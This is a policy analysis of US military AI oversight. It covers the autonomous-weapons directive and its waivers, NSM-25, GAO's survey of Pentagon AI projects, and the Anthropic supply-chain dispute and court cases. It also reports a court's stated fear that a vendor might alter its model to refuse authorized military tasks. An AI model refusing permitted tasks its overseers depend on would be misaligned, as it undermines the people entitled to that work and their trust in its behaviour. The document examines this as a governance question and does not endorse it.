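The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the Pentagon intends troops to use them. A drone could contain software for hunting targets on its own and still avoid review if the Pentagon meant troops to use only the setting that has a person confirm each target. Commanders would need approval before letting the drone hunt on its own, but the directive doesn't require engineers to remove the capability.

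Human Rights Watch asked for more clarity about who decides whether a weapon needs review. The directive calls for officials to document each exemption, and the working group can advise a military service that asks for help. But the directive doesn't require anyone outside the program to confirm the service's decision, so a service that wants a weapon quickly has considerable influence over whether the weapon faces senior review.

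The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need" at the request of any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman. The directive doesn't define that phrase, require a plan for a later review or limit how long a waiver lasts. The Brennan Center report is right that the standard is undefined, but calling the waiver another exemption makes it sound more automatic than it is.

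A waiver removes the senior approvals and the findings that go with them, but the separate duties to test the weapon, review its legality and design it for human judgment still apply. Lawyers and testers would still have to examine a hunting drone that received a waiver, but no senior official would have to confirm that they had finished before troops used it.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

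The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) interprets this as requiring broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than a person's approval of each shot. The primer quotes a 2018 US government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

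This interpretation fits the rest of the directive, which explains how officials may approve autonomous weapons. If human judgment meant approving every shot, no autonomous weapon could pass review, and the review would have no purpose.

With the hunting drone, the commander has to exercise judgment before launch by finding out whether civilians are nearby, choosing the square to search and the time limit, and checking that the software works in that terrain. But the commander's information gets older as the drone flies. If a fire engine drives into the square after 20 minutes, nobody may be watching. A five-minute flight over empty farmland is much less likely to meet something unexpected than a half-hour flight over a town. The directive requires a design that keeps the drone within the commander's limits or makes it stop or ask for instructions, but it doesn't set those limits.

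Toh and Ayoub want the directive to set minimum levels of human oversight between identifying a target and firing, so that an operator can correct a mistake. Such a rule could prevent many errors by the hunting drone, but it would also stop the drone from attacking after jamming had cut off its operator, which is when autonomy is most useful. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls this the strongest military argument for autonomy, but notes that the same loss of contact prevents people from calling the weapon back.

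There is a good case for a flexible standard, since a ship's missile defense and a drone searching for targets over a town need different kinds of supervision. But the Pentagon applies the standard case by case and doesn't publish its decisions, so outsiders can't tell what level of judgment it considered appropriate for a particular weapon, or whether it has lowered that level over time.

### What changed in 2023

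*NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023) calls the 2023 revision the first major update since 2012. Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the Pentagon attributed the update to changes in technology, security and the department's structure, and said the core of the directive was the same. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense mostly agreed. The document grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and a working group that made the review easier to follow, but it imposed no major new limits.

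Critics objected to the change from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence" in the directive's testing policy. Human Rights Watch called the new phrase weaker and counted six uses of it.

This comparison of the two phrases is fair, but "ensure" also appears in the 2023 directive's section on testing, which requires rigorous tests "to ensure" that weapons work as expected and are robust enough to minimize failures. No number of successful trials can guarantee that a weapon will work, so "sufficient confidence" more accurately describes what testers can provide.

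Toh and Ayoub's stronger objection is that the directive doesn't specify how to satisfy the standard. The directive ties the standard to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement and makes the under secretary for research responsible for setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. But it contains no numbers, so a drone that correctly identified nine launchers out of ten might pass or fail.

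The testing requirements apply to every weapon the directive covers, including those the testing office doesn't oversee. The office is supposed to oversee the development of standards for realistic tests and judge whether the weapons on its own list have met them. Hegseth's staff cuts therefore make the directive harder to carry out, though he has not changed its wording.

The other dispute is about "unintended engagements", which the directive is meant to make less likely. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to persons or objects" that operators did not intend to target, but the 2023 version changed this to force "against" such persons or objects. Human Rights Watch worries that the Pentagon could now disregard damage to civilian infrastructure near a legitimate target. An official told the group that the change was meant to broaden the definition to cover anything the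 weapon wrongly targets. Toh and Ayoub report this explanation slightly differently, as saying that the change clarified the rule without narrowing it.

Both critics leave out the end of the 2023 definition, which includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage" beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If the hunting drone destroyed a launcher and the blast also killed many people in a clinic next door, the strike could still count as an unintended engagement.

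The new wording may make a difference to smaller harms. If the blast only broke the clinic's generator, the 2012 phrase that the critics quote would cover this as damage to an object nobody meant to target, but the 2023 wording would cover it only if the damage was unacceptable. The official's reply about wrongly chosen targets doesn't address this case, so the critics may be right that the rule narrowed, though by less than they suggest.

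The revision also removed a reference to failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2019) had listed such failures among those the earlier policy sought to minimize. The Pentagon official told Human Rights Watch that the word "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". The new text still covers hacking, because it requires protection against unauthorized people "interfering" with a weapon.

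Some changes made the directive stricter. Before formal development, designers now have to limit attacks to a suitable area as well as a suitable time. The directive also specifies which changes to an approved weapon require a new review. The revision seems more to clarify the 2012 policy than to retreat from it, though a few phrases are looser.

### What is known about its use

In 2019, more than six years after the directive's first version, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The military may not have proposed any autonomous weapons outside the exempt classes, or officials may have classified borderline weapons as exempt. The spokesperson's statement doesn't list the weapons officials considered, so the reason remains unclear.

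At a briefing for civil society groups on 30 January 2023, an official declined to discuss "individual weapons systems" when asked whether any weapon had since gone through the review. The official added that the Pentagon was constantly discussing whether particular weapons fell under the directive. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service noted that senior officials still had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

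Congress has required more information in three successive defense laws. The 2024 NDAA requires the Pentagon to tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days. The 2025 law requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those that received waivers.

The 2026 law requires the Pentagon to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The notice must describe the weapon, explain the reason for the waiver and state how long it should last. It must be unclassified, though the Pentagon may add a classified annex.

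This is an improvement, but the notice can arrive after troops have already used the weapon. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the law doesn't require an update if a waiver lasts longer than planned. The notices also don't cover weapons that the Pentagon considers exempt, though some of these weapons may appear in the annual reports. The committees don't have to publish what they receive.

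### Whether the directive changed in 2026

The directive seems to still be in force, although Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed in March that Hegseth's January AI strategy had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. Later in March, the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as US policy. On 5 June, President Trump ordered Hegseth in *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, which would make little sense if the January strategy had already replaced it.

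NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the order had put an obscure document at the center of the argument over military AI. Its claim that the directive doesn't cover the use of AI or specific ways to test it is true of software that only recommends targets. But the directive requires rigorous testing of AI inside weapons, including checks that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms.

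The 90 days ended on 3 September, but as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update. It could have issued one privately, since the 2024 law requires it to inform the committees but not the public. The 2023 text is the latest known version, but officials may now be following a newer one.

There is also little public information about waivers. In July, Basumallik and colleagues discussed the new notices at length without mentioning any waiver. This is only weak evidence that the Pentagon had issued none, because the notices go to Congress.

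### Who answers for unlawful harm

Toh and Ayoub object that the review criteria don't specify when an autonomous weapon leaves so little room for human judgment that using it would break the laws of war. The directive leaves that decision to lawyers, who must review the legality of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon the Pentagon plans to acquire or modify, including those exempt from senior review. A weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians in its intended use should fail the legal review. A published list of unacceptable designs would still be useful, because the public can't see which designs the lawyers would reject.

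The report's claim that the directive doesn't address who will be accountable if one of these weapons causes unlawful collateral damage is a little too strong. Under the directive, anyone who authorizes, directs or operates the weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Pentagon personnel also "remain responsible" for developing and using AI. But the directive doesn't explain how to divide responsibility when several people contributed to a mistake.

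Defenders of the current approach can reply that autonomous weapons don't need a special rule, because the law of war already applies to people and governments whatever weapon they use. If a commander sends a drone to hunt for launchers over a crowded market, knowing that its software confuses launchers with delivery trucks, the commander is responsible just as if troops had shelled the market.

It is less helpful when nobody knew of the danger. Suppose the commander sends the drone out at dusk, relying on a report that the software is accurate, and the drone hits a bus. The testers had tried the software only in daylight, and the manufacturer never mentioned this. War crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness, so perhaps no individual has committed one. The United States would still be responsible for any violation of international law by its forces, but that wouldn't establish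 who should have noticed the missing tests.

A faulty missile can create the same problem, but with an autonomous weapon, more of the important decisions happen before the mission and involve more people. Senior review should at least leave a record of who approved the drone and for what conditions, so an investigator could check whether anyone had considered dusk. If the review was waived, that record might not exist, so the vague standard for waivers also makes it harder to hold people accountable.

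Trump's June memorandum doesn't resolve this, because its passage on commanders' accountability is about protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties, not foreign civilians in war. Toh and Ayoub also want guidance on the responsibility of commercial developers, but the directive applies only to organizations within the Pentagon. Making a company liable would take a contract or a law. The Pentagon could, however, require units to identify who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and stopping an autonomous weapon's use of force, as the House's draft of the 2027 NDAA proposes.

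## Rules for military AI outside weapons, and the dispute with Anthropic

Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover software that only recommends a target, so it wouldn't apply to Maven if the system ranked a clinic as a probable weapons store and a bomber crew destroyed it. Any limits on such software have to come from other sources, such as the AI principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, the NSM-25 memorandum the White House issued in 2024, and the conditions some vendors attach to the use of their products. The Pentagon and one vendor, Anthropic, went to court in 2026 after a dispute over such conditions.

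### The 2020 principles and the vendors' worksheets

In February 2020, during Trump's first term, the Pentagon adopted the principles that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. For Maven, this would mean that officers remain responsible for strikes based on its rankings and that its developers look for unintended bias. Staff should be able to trace how it produced a result, testers should check it for each intended use, and operators should be able to shut it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

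Few people would object to these principles, partly because they are so general. They don't specify an error rate for "reliable", so a program that mistakes one clinic in 20 for a weapons store might or might not comply.

The principles also don't bind anyone by themselves. Toh and Ayoub point out that the Pentagon can make them binding by writing them into directives or contracts, as it did for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09.

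A second memorandum, in May 2021, set out six tenets for putting the principles into practice, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined the results. Alissa Czyz, who directed the study, told NPR that the tenets were something the department had "signaled that should be implemented" rather than a formal instruction.

In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit tried to make the principles more practical by writing its own guidelines and giving vendors worksheets, with questions such as how they would prevent someone from manipulating a model and how they would evaluate its performance. In a 2022 review, the unit found that vendors tended to leave out sensitive information, and sometimes basic details of how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check the answers and was "dependent on vendors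 to self-monitor". According to Toh and Ayoub, the unit removed the guidelines from its website in 2025, and it is unclear whether anyone still follows them.

Vendors have a legitimate reason to be brief, since the details of an algorithm may be their most valuable trade secret. But a worksheet is of little use if nobody can check the answers. A company could truthfully say it had tested its software on thousands of new images without mentioning that they all showed the same desert.

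### What NSM-25 requires

NSM-25 has more force because it is a presidential order that gives agencies specific duties. It seems to cover software that identifies targets, though not autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons.

A framework issued with the memorandum prohibits some uses of AI. For example, agencies may not use it to remove people from critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They also may not use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they have tested it rigorously and trained staff oversee it. The second rule, in effect a testing requirement, is the one most relevant to the clinic.

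Toh and Ayoub argue that most of the prohibitions are narrow. They cite the ban on using AI to infer someone's emotional state, which has an exception for a "lawful and justified reason". An agency might claim that combat is such a reason, even though critics consider the method pseudoscientific.

Permitted uses that are "high-impact" need extra safeguards. Toh and Ayoub's examples include tracking people for military action based on their biometric markers alone and classifying someone as a terrorist. The agency has to assess the likely effects, test the system and reduce bias, partly by training the people who operate it.

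These examples don't include ranking a building, but it could still qualify under the framework's general definition, which covers AI output that serves as a principal basis for a decision with significant risks to safety or human rights. An official could argue that Maven's ranking was only one input, since an analyst and a commander also had to agree. Automation bias weakens that argument, because the analyst and commander may in practice defer to the ranking.

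### The waivers

An agency's chief AI officer may waive the safeguards on any of three grounds:

- they would do exceptionally grave damage to national security
- they would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety
- they would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations"

A waiver lasts for up to a year, but the officer can renew it indefinitely.

Practices meant to reduce risks to privacy or safety can sometimes increase them, though Toh and Ayoub find it unclear how. To check whether a face-recognition program works equally well for different ethnic groups, an agency may have to collect and label photographs of many more people, which intrudes somewhat on their privacy. Switching off a missile-warning tool until someone finishes an impact assessment could leave troops less safe.

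The report's objection to setting aside safeguards that impede critical agency operations is stronger. Almost any safeguard impedes something, and in wartime a commander can describe almost any targeting task as critical. The memorandum leaves the judgment to the agency's own AI chief, whose job may also include getting AI into use quickly. GAO found that the same Pentagon office leads both the adoption of AI and the oversight of its responsible use.

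Outsiders would have trouble finding out how often officials used these waivers. Agencies must keep an inventory of high-impact uses, but they don't have to give it to Congress or describe the systems to the public. AI oversight staff report to their agency heads every year, and agencies need to publish those reports only "to the greatest extent practicable". No independent body checks compliance, and the memorandum doesn't provide a remedy for people harmed by mistakes. Classification explains some of this secrecy, but congressional committees can already receive classified details of waivers for autonomous weapons and could receive an inventory the same way.

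### Whether NSM-25 still applies

The legal status of NSM-25 became doubtful in 2025 and 2026. The memorandum grew out of a 2023 Biden order on AI that Trump has rescinded. When Toh and Ayoub's report came out in March 2026, NSM-25 was still in place and the administration was considering how to update it. Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued that June, overlaps with it and may have replaced all or part of it.

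It is therefore unclear whether the 2024 rules still governed Maven in December 2026, or whether Trump had formally repealed them. Even if he had not, the Pentagon has since told its AI office to revise its own guidance in a different direction.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January changed what the Pentagon means by "responsible AI". According to GAO, it now involves using models free from vendor usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The strategy also made a model's "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying it, set new deadlines for AI projects, and called for measuring new tools by their effect on the mission. It directed the AI office to update existing policy to match, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

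Hegseth gave his reasons in a January speech at SpaceX, quoted by NPR. He said the Pentagon's committees took months or years to act, and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people intend.)

The Pentagon's own 2022 plan argued the opposite, that responsible AI would speed up adoption because troops hesitate to use software they don't trust. Both arguments can be right at different stages. Skipping a review may get software to a unit sooner, but the unit may stop using it if it mislabels a bus in the first week.

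The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office, formerly the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), is responsible for the strategy. Until August 2025 it reported to the deputy secretary of defense, and it now reports to a lower-ranking official, the under secretary for research and engineering. The Pentagon renamed it on 13 November 2026, following Trump's direction to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported. Its programs, including support for Maven, continue unchanged.

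The new website of the Defense Department's frontier AI office matters more than its new name. Experts told Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, that the office should give the public more information, as its predecessor did.

### GAO's ten projects

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon from 12 June to 14 August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's blog post on the study, *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), lists them as the five military services, the defense intelligence, mapping and threat reduction agencies, and the special operations and cyber commands. The projects included software that recognizes targets automatically and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

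| Answer or finding | Number out of ten |
|---|---|
| Had taken at least one step to apply the tenet on governance | 10 |
| Had set up oversight bodies in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities | 7 |
| Expected continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 |
| Had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Reported no requirements that matched the tenets | 4 |

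The last row is the most troubling. In Pentagon purchasing, requirements formally list what a system must be able to do, and testers judge the system against them. If no requirement reflects the tenets, a system can pass every test without anyone checking, for example, whether operators can tell when its output is uncertain.

Seven officials expected monitoring, and the other three said they didn't know whether it would happen. A unit would need monitoring to discover that software trained on one landscape had started to fail in another. The software's confidence scores may not reveal the problem, as the Air Force learned from its missile recognizer.

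NPR presented the six projects with identified risks as a cause for concern. The four projects with no identified risks may be more concerning, because every tool for use in combat has some risks and these teams may not have looked for them. Czyz said some of the projects were at an early stage, which could partly explain the lack of identified risks.

GAO also looked at only ten projects, fewer than 3 percent of the 378 AI uses that officials counted across the Pentagon in February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. GAO warned that its results can't show how common these problems are. It conducted the survey before Hegseth's January strategy but updated its descriptions of the projects through March 2026.

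### A council that stopped meeting

GAO's evidence about the central office is firmer because it doesn't depend on a sample. The council that coordinates work on responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, such as a toolkit for generative AI. The gap began before Hegseth took office and covered nearly all of GAO's survey period.

Four parts of the Pentagon said that during those months they ran into problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, struggled to learn what others were doing as it set up its own oversight system. The council has since resumed meeting but still has no charter, so it isn't required to keep meeting.

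A 2023 memo authorized ten positions for the division that runs the program, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were still incomplete.

Two complaints in the survey suggest that more staff would not be enough. The Marine Corps said responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where much of the sensitive targeting work takes place. The Air Force said it could get too little information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of vendors' proprietary models. The Defense Innovation Unit had found a similar problem in 2022.

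GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out older GAO recommendations on AI. The Pentagon agreed to both new recommendations by email but had not acted on either by 22 October, only eight days after the study came out. The tenets would remain advice even if the Pentagon carried out both.

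### The break with Anthropic

When public rules are weak, a vendor's conditions can become the clearest limits on what the military does with a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", in the words of a court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

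Hegseth's strategy conflicted with both prohibitions. In January he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 27 February to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

Amodei explained the two refusals in a public statement that day. He argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defense. On surveillance, he was concerned that the law hadn't caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

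The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use but objected to a private company deciding what the military could do within the law. If a commander has to ask a supplier about an unclear case, the answer may come too late, and the officials elected or appointed to make such decisions no longer control them.

If the Pentagon didn't want to do either of these things, accepting the two limits would have had little effect on it in the short term. Anthropic would have given up little by dropping the limits if it had trusted the government's assurances. The dispute was mainly about who should decide what happens when the Pentagon's intentions or the law change.

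Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and announced that they would treat it as a supply-chain risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice by email the next day. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. The designation also restricts contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

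### OpenAI's agreement

Just after the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The company says the contract permits all lawful uses but forbids using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control.

OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each shot, so a weapon that fires without that approval might comply if it passed senior review. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, which would protect the limits from later changes in policy. It also says it will provide its models only through the cloud and keep control of the safety software around them. A model that runs in a distant data center is hard to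 build into a drone that has to work without a radio link, so the cloud restriction may be a better safeguard than the wording about human control.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. In late August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled against one designation, finding that Claude posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

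On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets agencies exclude products that someone might sabotage or otherwise manipulate. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing authorized tasks, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

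The majority's concern is real, because a company can change its model's behavior with an update, and the military may not notice until the model refuses a task. Ending Anthropic's own contract would not have solved this, because other contractors had built Claude into their products. The Brennan Center notes that Maven used Claude to speed up target analysis.

But Anthropic had stated its limits openly and refused to sign new terms, which is very different from secretly altering a product. In its 13 October petition for a rehearing, the company argued that the ruling would give the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that in the petition Anthropic also accused Hegseth of denying it the notice and chance to respond that the 2018 law requires.

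Because the two designations have different legal bases, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude under the one that survived. The 180 days for removing Claude ended on 2 September, but Huamani described the removal as ongoing on 25 September. The full appeals court could change the result. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

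### Can a vendor's terms replace public rules?

Anthropic's two limits would not have protected the clinic. One prohibited fully autonomous weapons, but in this example Maven only recommends the target and a person approves the strike. The other restricted surveillance of Americans, and most people at risk from American airstrikes live in other countries.

A vendor can also loosen its terms, as Anthropic did for national security work. Voters didn't choose the vendor's managers, and Congress can't easily question them about a classified contract. The company may be unable to see how a unit uses its model on a classified network. If it refuses a request, the Pentagon can turn to a competitor.

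Still, these terms had some advantages over the government's own. They were short and definite, and they had no open-ended waivers like those in NSM-25. A company can also enforce a contract, while nobody can sue the Pentagon for ignoring a tenet. Until Congress sets limits, removing a vendor's conditions may leave some uses with no clear rule. For example, an "any lawful use" clause does not require targeting software to meet any standard of accuracy, because no law sets one.

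The two refusals deserve different treatment. Whether the government should be able to analyze Americans' data on a huge scale is a political question that Congress is better suited to answer than a company. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was partly a technical warning, like a manufacturer's statement that a missile won't work below a certain temperature. The Pentagon doesn't have to agree with such a warning, but it should want to hear it, since its own reviewers have complained that vendors reveal too little. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If other vendors reach the same conclusion, they will have another reason not to disclose their models' weaknesses.

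## How the Pentagon buys AI and what it can then inspect

The Pentagon can make disclosure of a model's weaknesses a condition of the sale, even if the vendor would prefer not to disclose them. It has the most leverage before it signs, while it can still choose another supplier. Toh and Ayoub argue that Congress and the Pentagon are weakening the rules that protect buyers just as a few technology companies sell the military more AI.

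### How big the new contractors are

Palantir and Anduril together earned about $1.8 billion from defense in fiscal 2025, or 2.4 percent of what Lockheed Martin earned. A 1 percent rise in Lockheed's revenue would be worth $760 million.

Anduril and Palantir stand out for the growth of their defense revenue, which rose at median annual rates of 143 percent and 54 percent, respectively, between 2016 and 2025. One unusual year can't distort a median, but the measure treats a jump from $5 million to $12 million the same as one from $500 million to $1.2 billion. Anduril was founded in 2017, so its median includes years when a single contract could multiply its revenue. From 2019 to 2025, its revenue grew by an average of about 80 percent a year. At 143 percent a year, it would have reached $5.6 billion by 2025.

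Rapid growth isn't unique to AI companies either. Tutor Perini, a construction firm, had a higher median than Palantir, at 62 percent.

The report also compares Palantir and Anduril each with the 20 contractors whose revenue was closest to its own in the year it first passed $10 million. This is fairer because the companies all started from a similar base. Palantir and Anduril still far outgrew the others. But Toh and Ayoub picked these two companies knowing they had succeeded, so the comparison can't show that defense start-ups in general are doing well.

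Palantir also spends heavily on lobbying relative to its defense revenue. In 2025 it spent about $4,900 for every million dollars of that revenue, compared with about $150 for Lockheed, which spent $11.7 million in total. Some of Palantir's lobbying presumably concerned its other business, such as software for immigration enforcement.

Toh and Ayoub list eight Trump appointees who came from defense technology companies or investment firms. Only two of them, Obadal at the Army and Jacob Helberg at the State Department, had worked for Palantir or Anduril. Of the eight, Stephen Feinberg, who previously ran the investment firm Cerberus, may have the most power over weapons oversight. As deputy secretary of defense, he can waive senior review of an autonomous weapon, and he reviews the testing office's requests for contractors. Having these powers isn't evidence that he has used them to help any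 company.

### Buying Maven by three routes

If the Army wants another $20 million of licenses for the Maven Smart System, it can't compare bids, because only Palantir sells them. The purchasing method determines what the Army learns about the price.

The Pentagon traditionally buys through contracts under the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962. When there is too little price competition, the act requires the seller to hand over its cost and pricing data, such as labor costs and invoices from comparable sales, and to certify that they are "accurate, complete and current". The two sides then negotiate. For example, if the Army later found that Palantir had left out a cheaper sale to another customer, it could claim a price adjustment.

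Congress originally applied this rule to contracts above $100,000. Inflation would have raised the threshold to about $1.1 million by 2025, but the 2026 NDAA set it at $10 million. A high threshold makes it easier for companies to avoid the rule by splitting contracts. The $20 million order would still exceed it, but two $9 million orders would not. TransDigm, which sells spare parts, avoided providing certified data on 95 percent of its contracts from 2017 to 2019 and made $20.8 million in excess profits. Adjusted for inflation, the Brennan Center's proposed threshold of $750,000 would be stricter than the original law.

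The 2026 law also exempts "nontraditional" contractors, meant to be companies that don't usually work for the Pentagon. The label is loose, and Palantir qualified for it in 2024 when it won a different kind of agreement.

The commercial-item exemption is another way to avoid certification. The rationale is that competition already keeps prices down for companies that sell to the public. In the 1990s Congress extended the exemption to military products "of a type" that the public or businesses customarily use. The Pentagon has bought Maven licenses this way, including under a September 2024 contract worth up to $100 million that expanded access across the military services.

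Maven's data analysis appears similar to that in software Palantir sells to companies for managing supply chains. Few of those companies need to handle classified information or choose targets, so the prices they pay, which a contracting officer could look up, are a poor guide to what Maven should cost. Toh and Ayoub point out that Honeywell doubled the price of the Chinook helicopter's engine after the Pentagon classed the engine as commercial.

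The Army could also use an other transaction agreement, which is exempt from the certification rule and laws requiring competition. Congress created these agreements in 1989 to attract partners such as universities. By GAO's count, the Pentagon's spending through them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. Special Operations Command used one to buy Gotham, Palantir's older targeting software, and had committed $112 million of a possible $117 million. In March 2025, Hegseth told the Pentagon to buy software by default through either these agreements or a procedure that treats every purchase as commercial.

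The Pentagon gives about half of these agreements to consortia, which are groups of companies that bid together. Public records do not always list every member or how they divide the money. Most of the spending has gone to big traditional contractors, so the agreements have done less to bring in newcomers than Congress hoped.

Much of this part of the report is about price, which is only indirectly related to safety. Certified invoices could show whether the Army was overpaying for Maven, but not whether the software mistook clinics for weapons stores. Other transaction agreements are more relevant to safety because they can let companies keep intellectual property that the military needs to examine.

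### What the military needs to see

Data rights determine what a buyer may do with a vendor's software, technical information and results. The government may get some of these rights if it helps pay for development, but when it buys commercial software, it usually accepts a license similar to the one other customers get.

Different kinds of inspection require different permissions. Testers could measure how often Maven mislabels clinics by running it on new pictures and counting the mistakes, as long as the license allowed this. They might need to see the training images, the settings and a record of which version produced each result to find out why it mislabels them. They might also need the right to share the code if they wanted another company to fix the fault. If the Army has paid only for the right to use the software, it may have to ask Palantir for these materials and any further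 rights.

Asking later can be expensive. Early in the F-35 fighter program, the Pentagon left maintenance to the manufacturer, Lockheed, and has since had trouble overseeing repairs and controlling costs. The Army could face similar trouble after combining 75 Palantir contracts into one in 2025. A single agreement is simpler to manage, but as more units come to depend on the software, it becomes harder for the Army to credibly threaten to leave Palantir.

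The Maven program at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses AI to find possible targets in images. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that Maven officials struggled to decide which rights they would need to keep future contracts competitive. They met with lawyers and contracting staff for two days about this and still wanted more training afterward. If one of the Pentagon's best-known AI programs found this difficult, smaller offices probably do too.

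### Who designs and grades the tests

The Pentagon also relies on industry to help decide what counts as a good result. It hired Scale AI, a company that labels training data, to develop a framework for testing large language models for military use. A contract for testing and evaluating such models is worth up to $50 million, of which $5 million has been obligated. Scale AI also won a contract to build prototype models for mission planning, so it could benefit from tests that favor its own products.

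The Pentagon has a practical reason to hire such a company. Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed had limited access to technical experts, and standards officials told the auditors that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist. Scale AI's involvement is less worrying if the Pentagon chooses the test questions, keeps them secret and grades the answers itself. The White House budget office similarly tells federal agencies to test AI on data that the vendor can't access and that closely resemble the data in real use. But Toh and Ayoub note that the office's AI rules don't cover national security uses, so they would not bind the people testing Maven.

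Some industry leaders want to go further and let "more mature vendors" certify that they have tested their own software enough. This could save time on routine updates, such as a new map color, and a company with thousands of customers may find ordinary bugs faster than the Army can. It would be much riskier for a targeting model. Commercial customers don't use the software on damaged buildings or against an enemy who is trying to fool it, so a vendor's good record with them would be little evidence of how it performs in those conditions. This is still a proposal, and the report uses a comparison with Boeing to warn of what could happen if the Pentagon adopted it.

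### The network the Army couldn't see into

The report's best example of poor visibility is Next Generation Command and Control, a network meant to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril leads a team, including Palantir and Microsoft, that is building a prototype under a $100 million award. The U.S. Army made the award through an other transaction agreement, according to its *Army Announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) Prototype Award* (2025).

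Seven weeks after that announcement, on 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorizing the prototype, wrote a memo calling it "very high risk". "We cannot verify that the software itself is secure," Chiulli wrote. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo* (2025) reports that any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance, and that the system kept no log of what they did. The Army had not assessed the security of some outside companies' applications. One contained 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 possible flaws awaiting assessment.

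Without the log, investigating civilian deaths would also have been harder. If a unit had used the network to plan a strike on a clinic, investigators might not have been able to find out who had seen a warning about the building.

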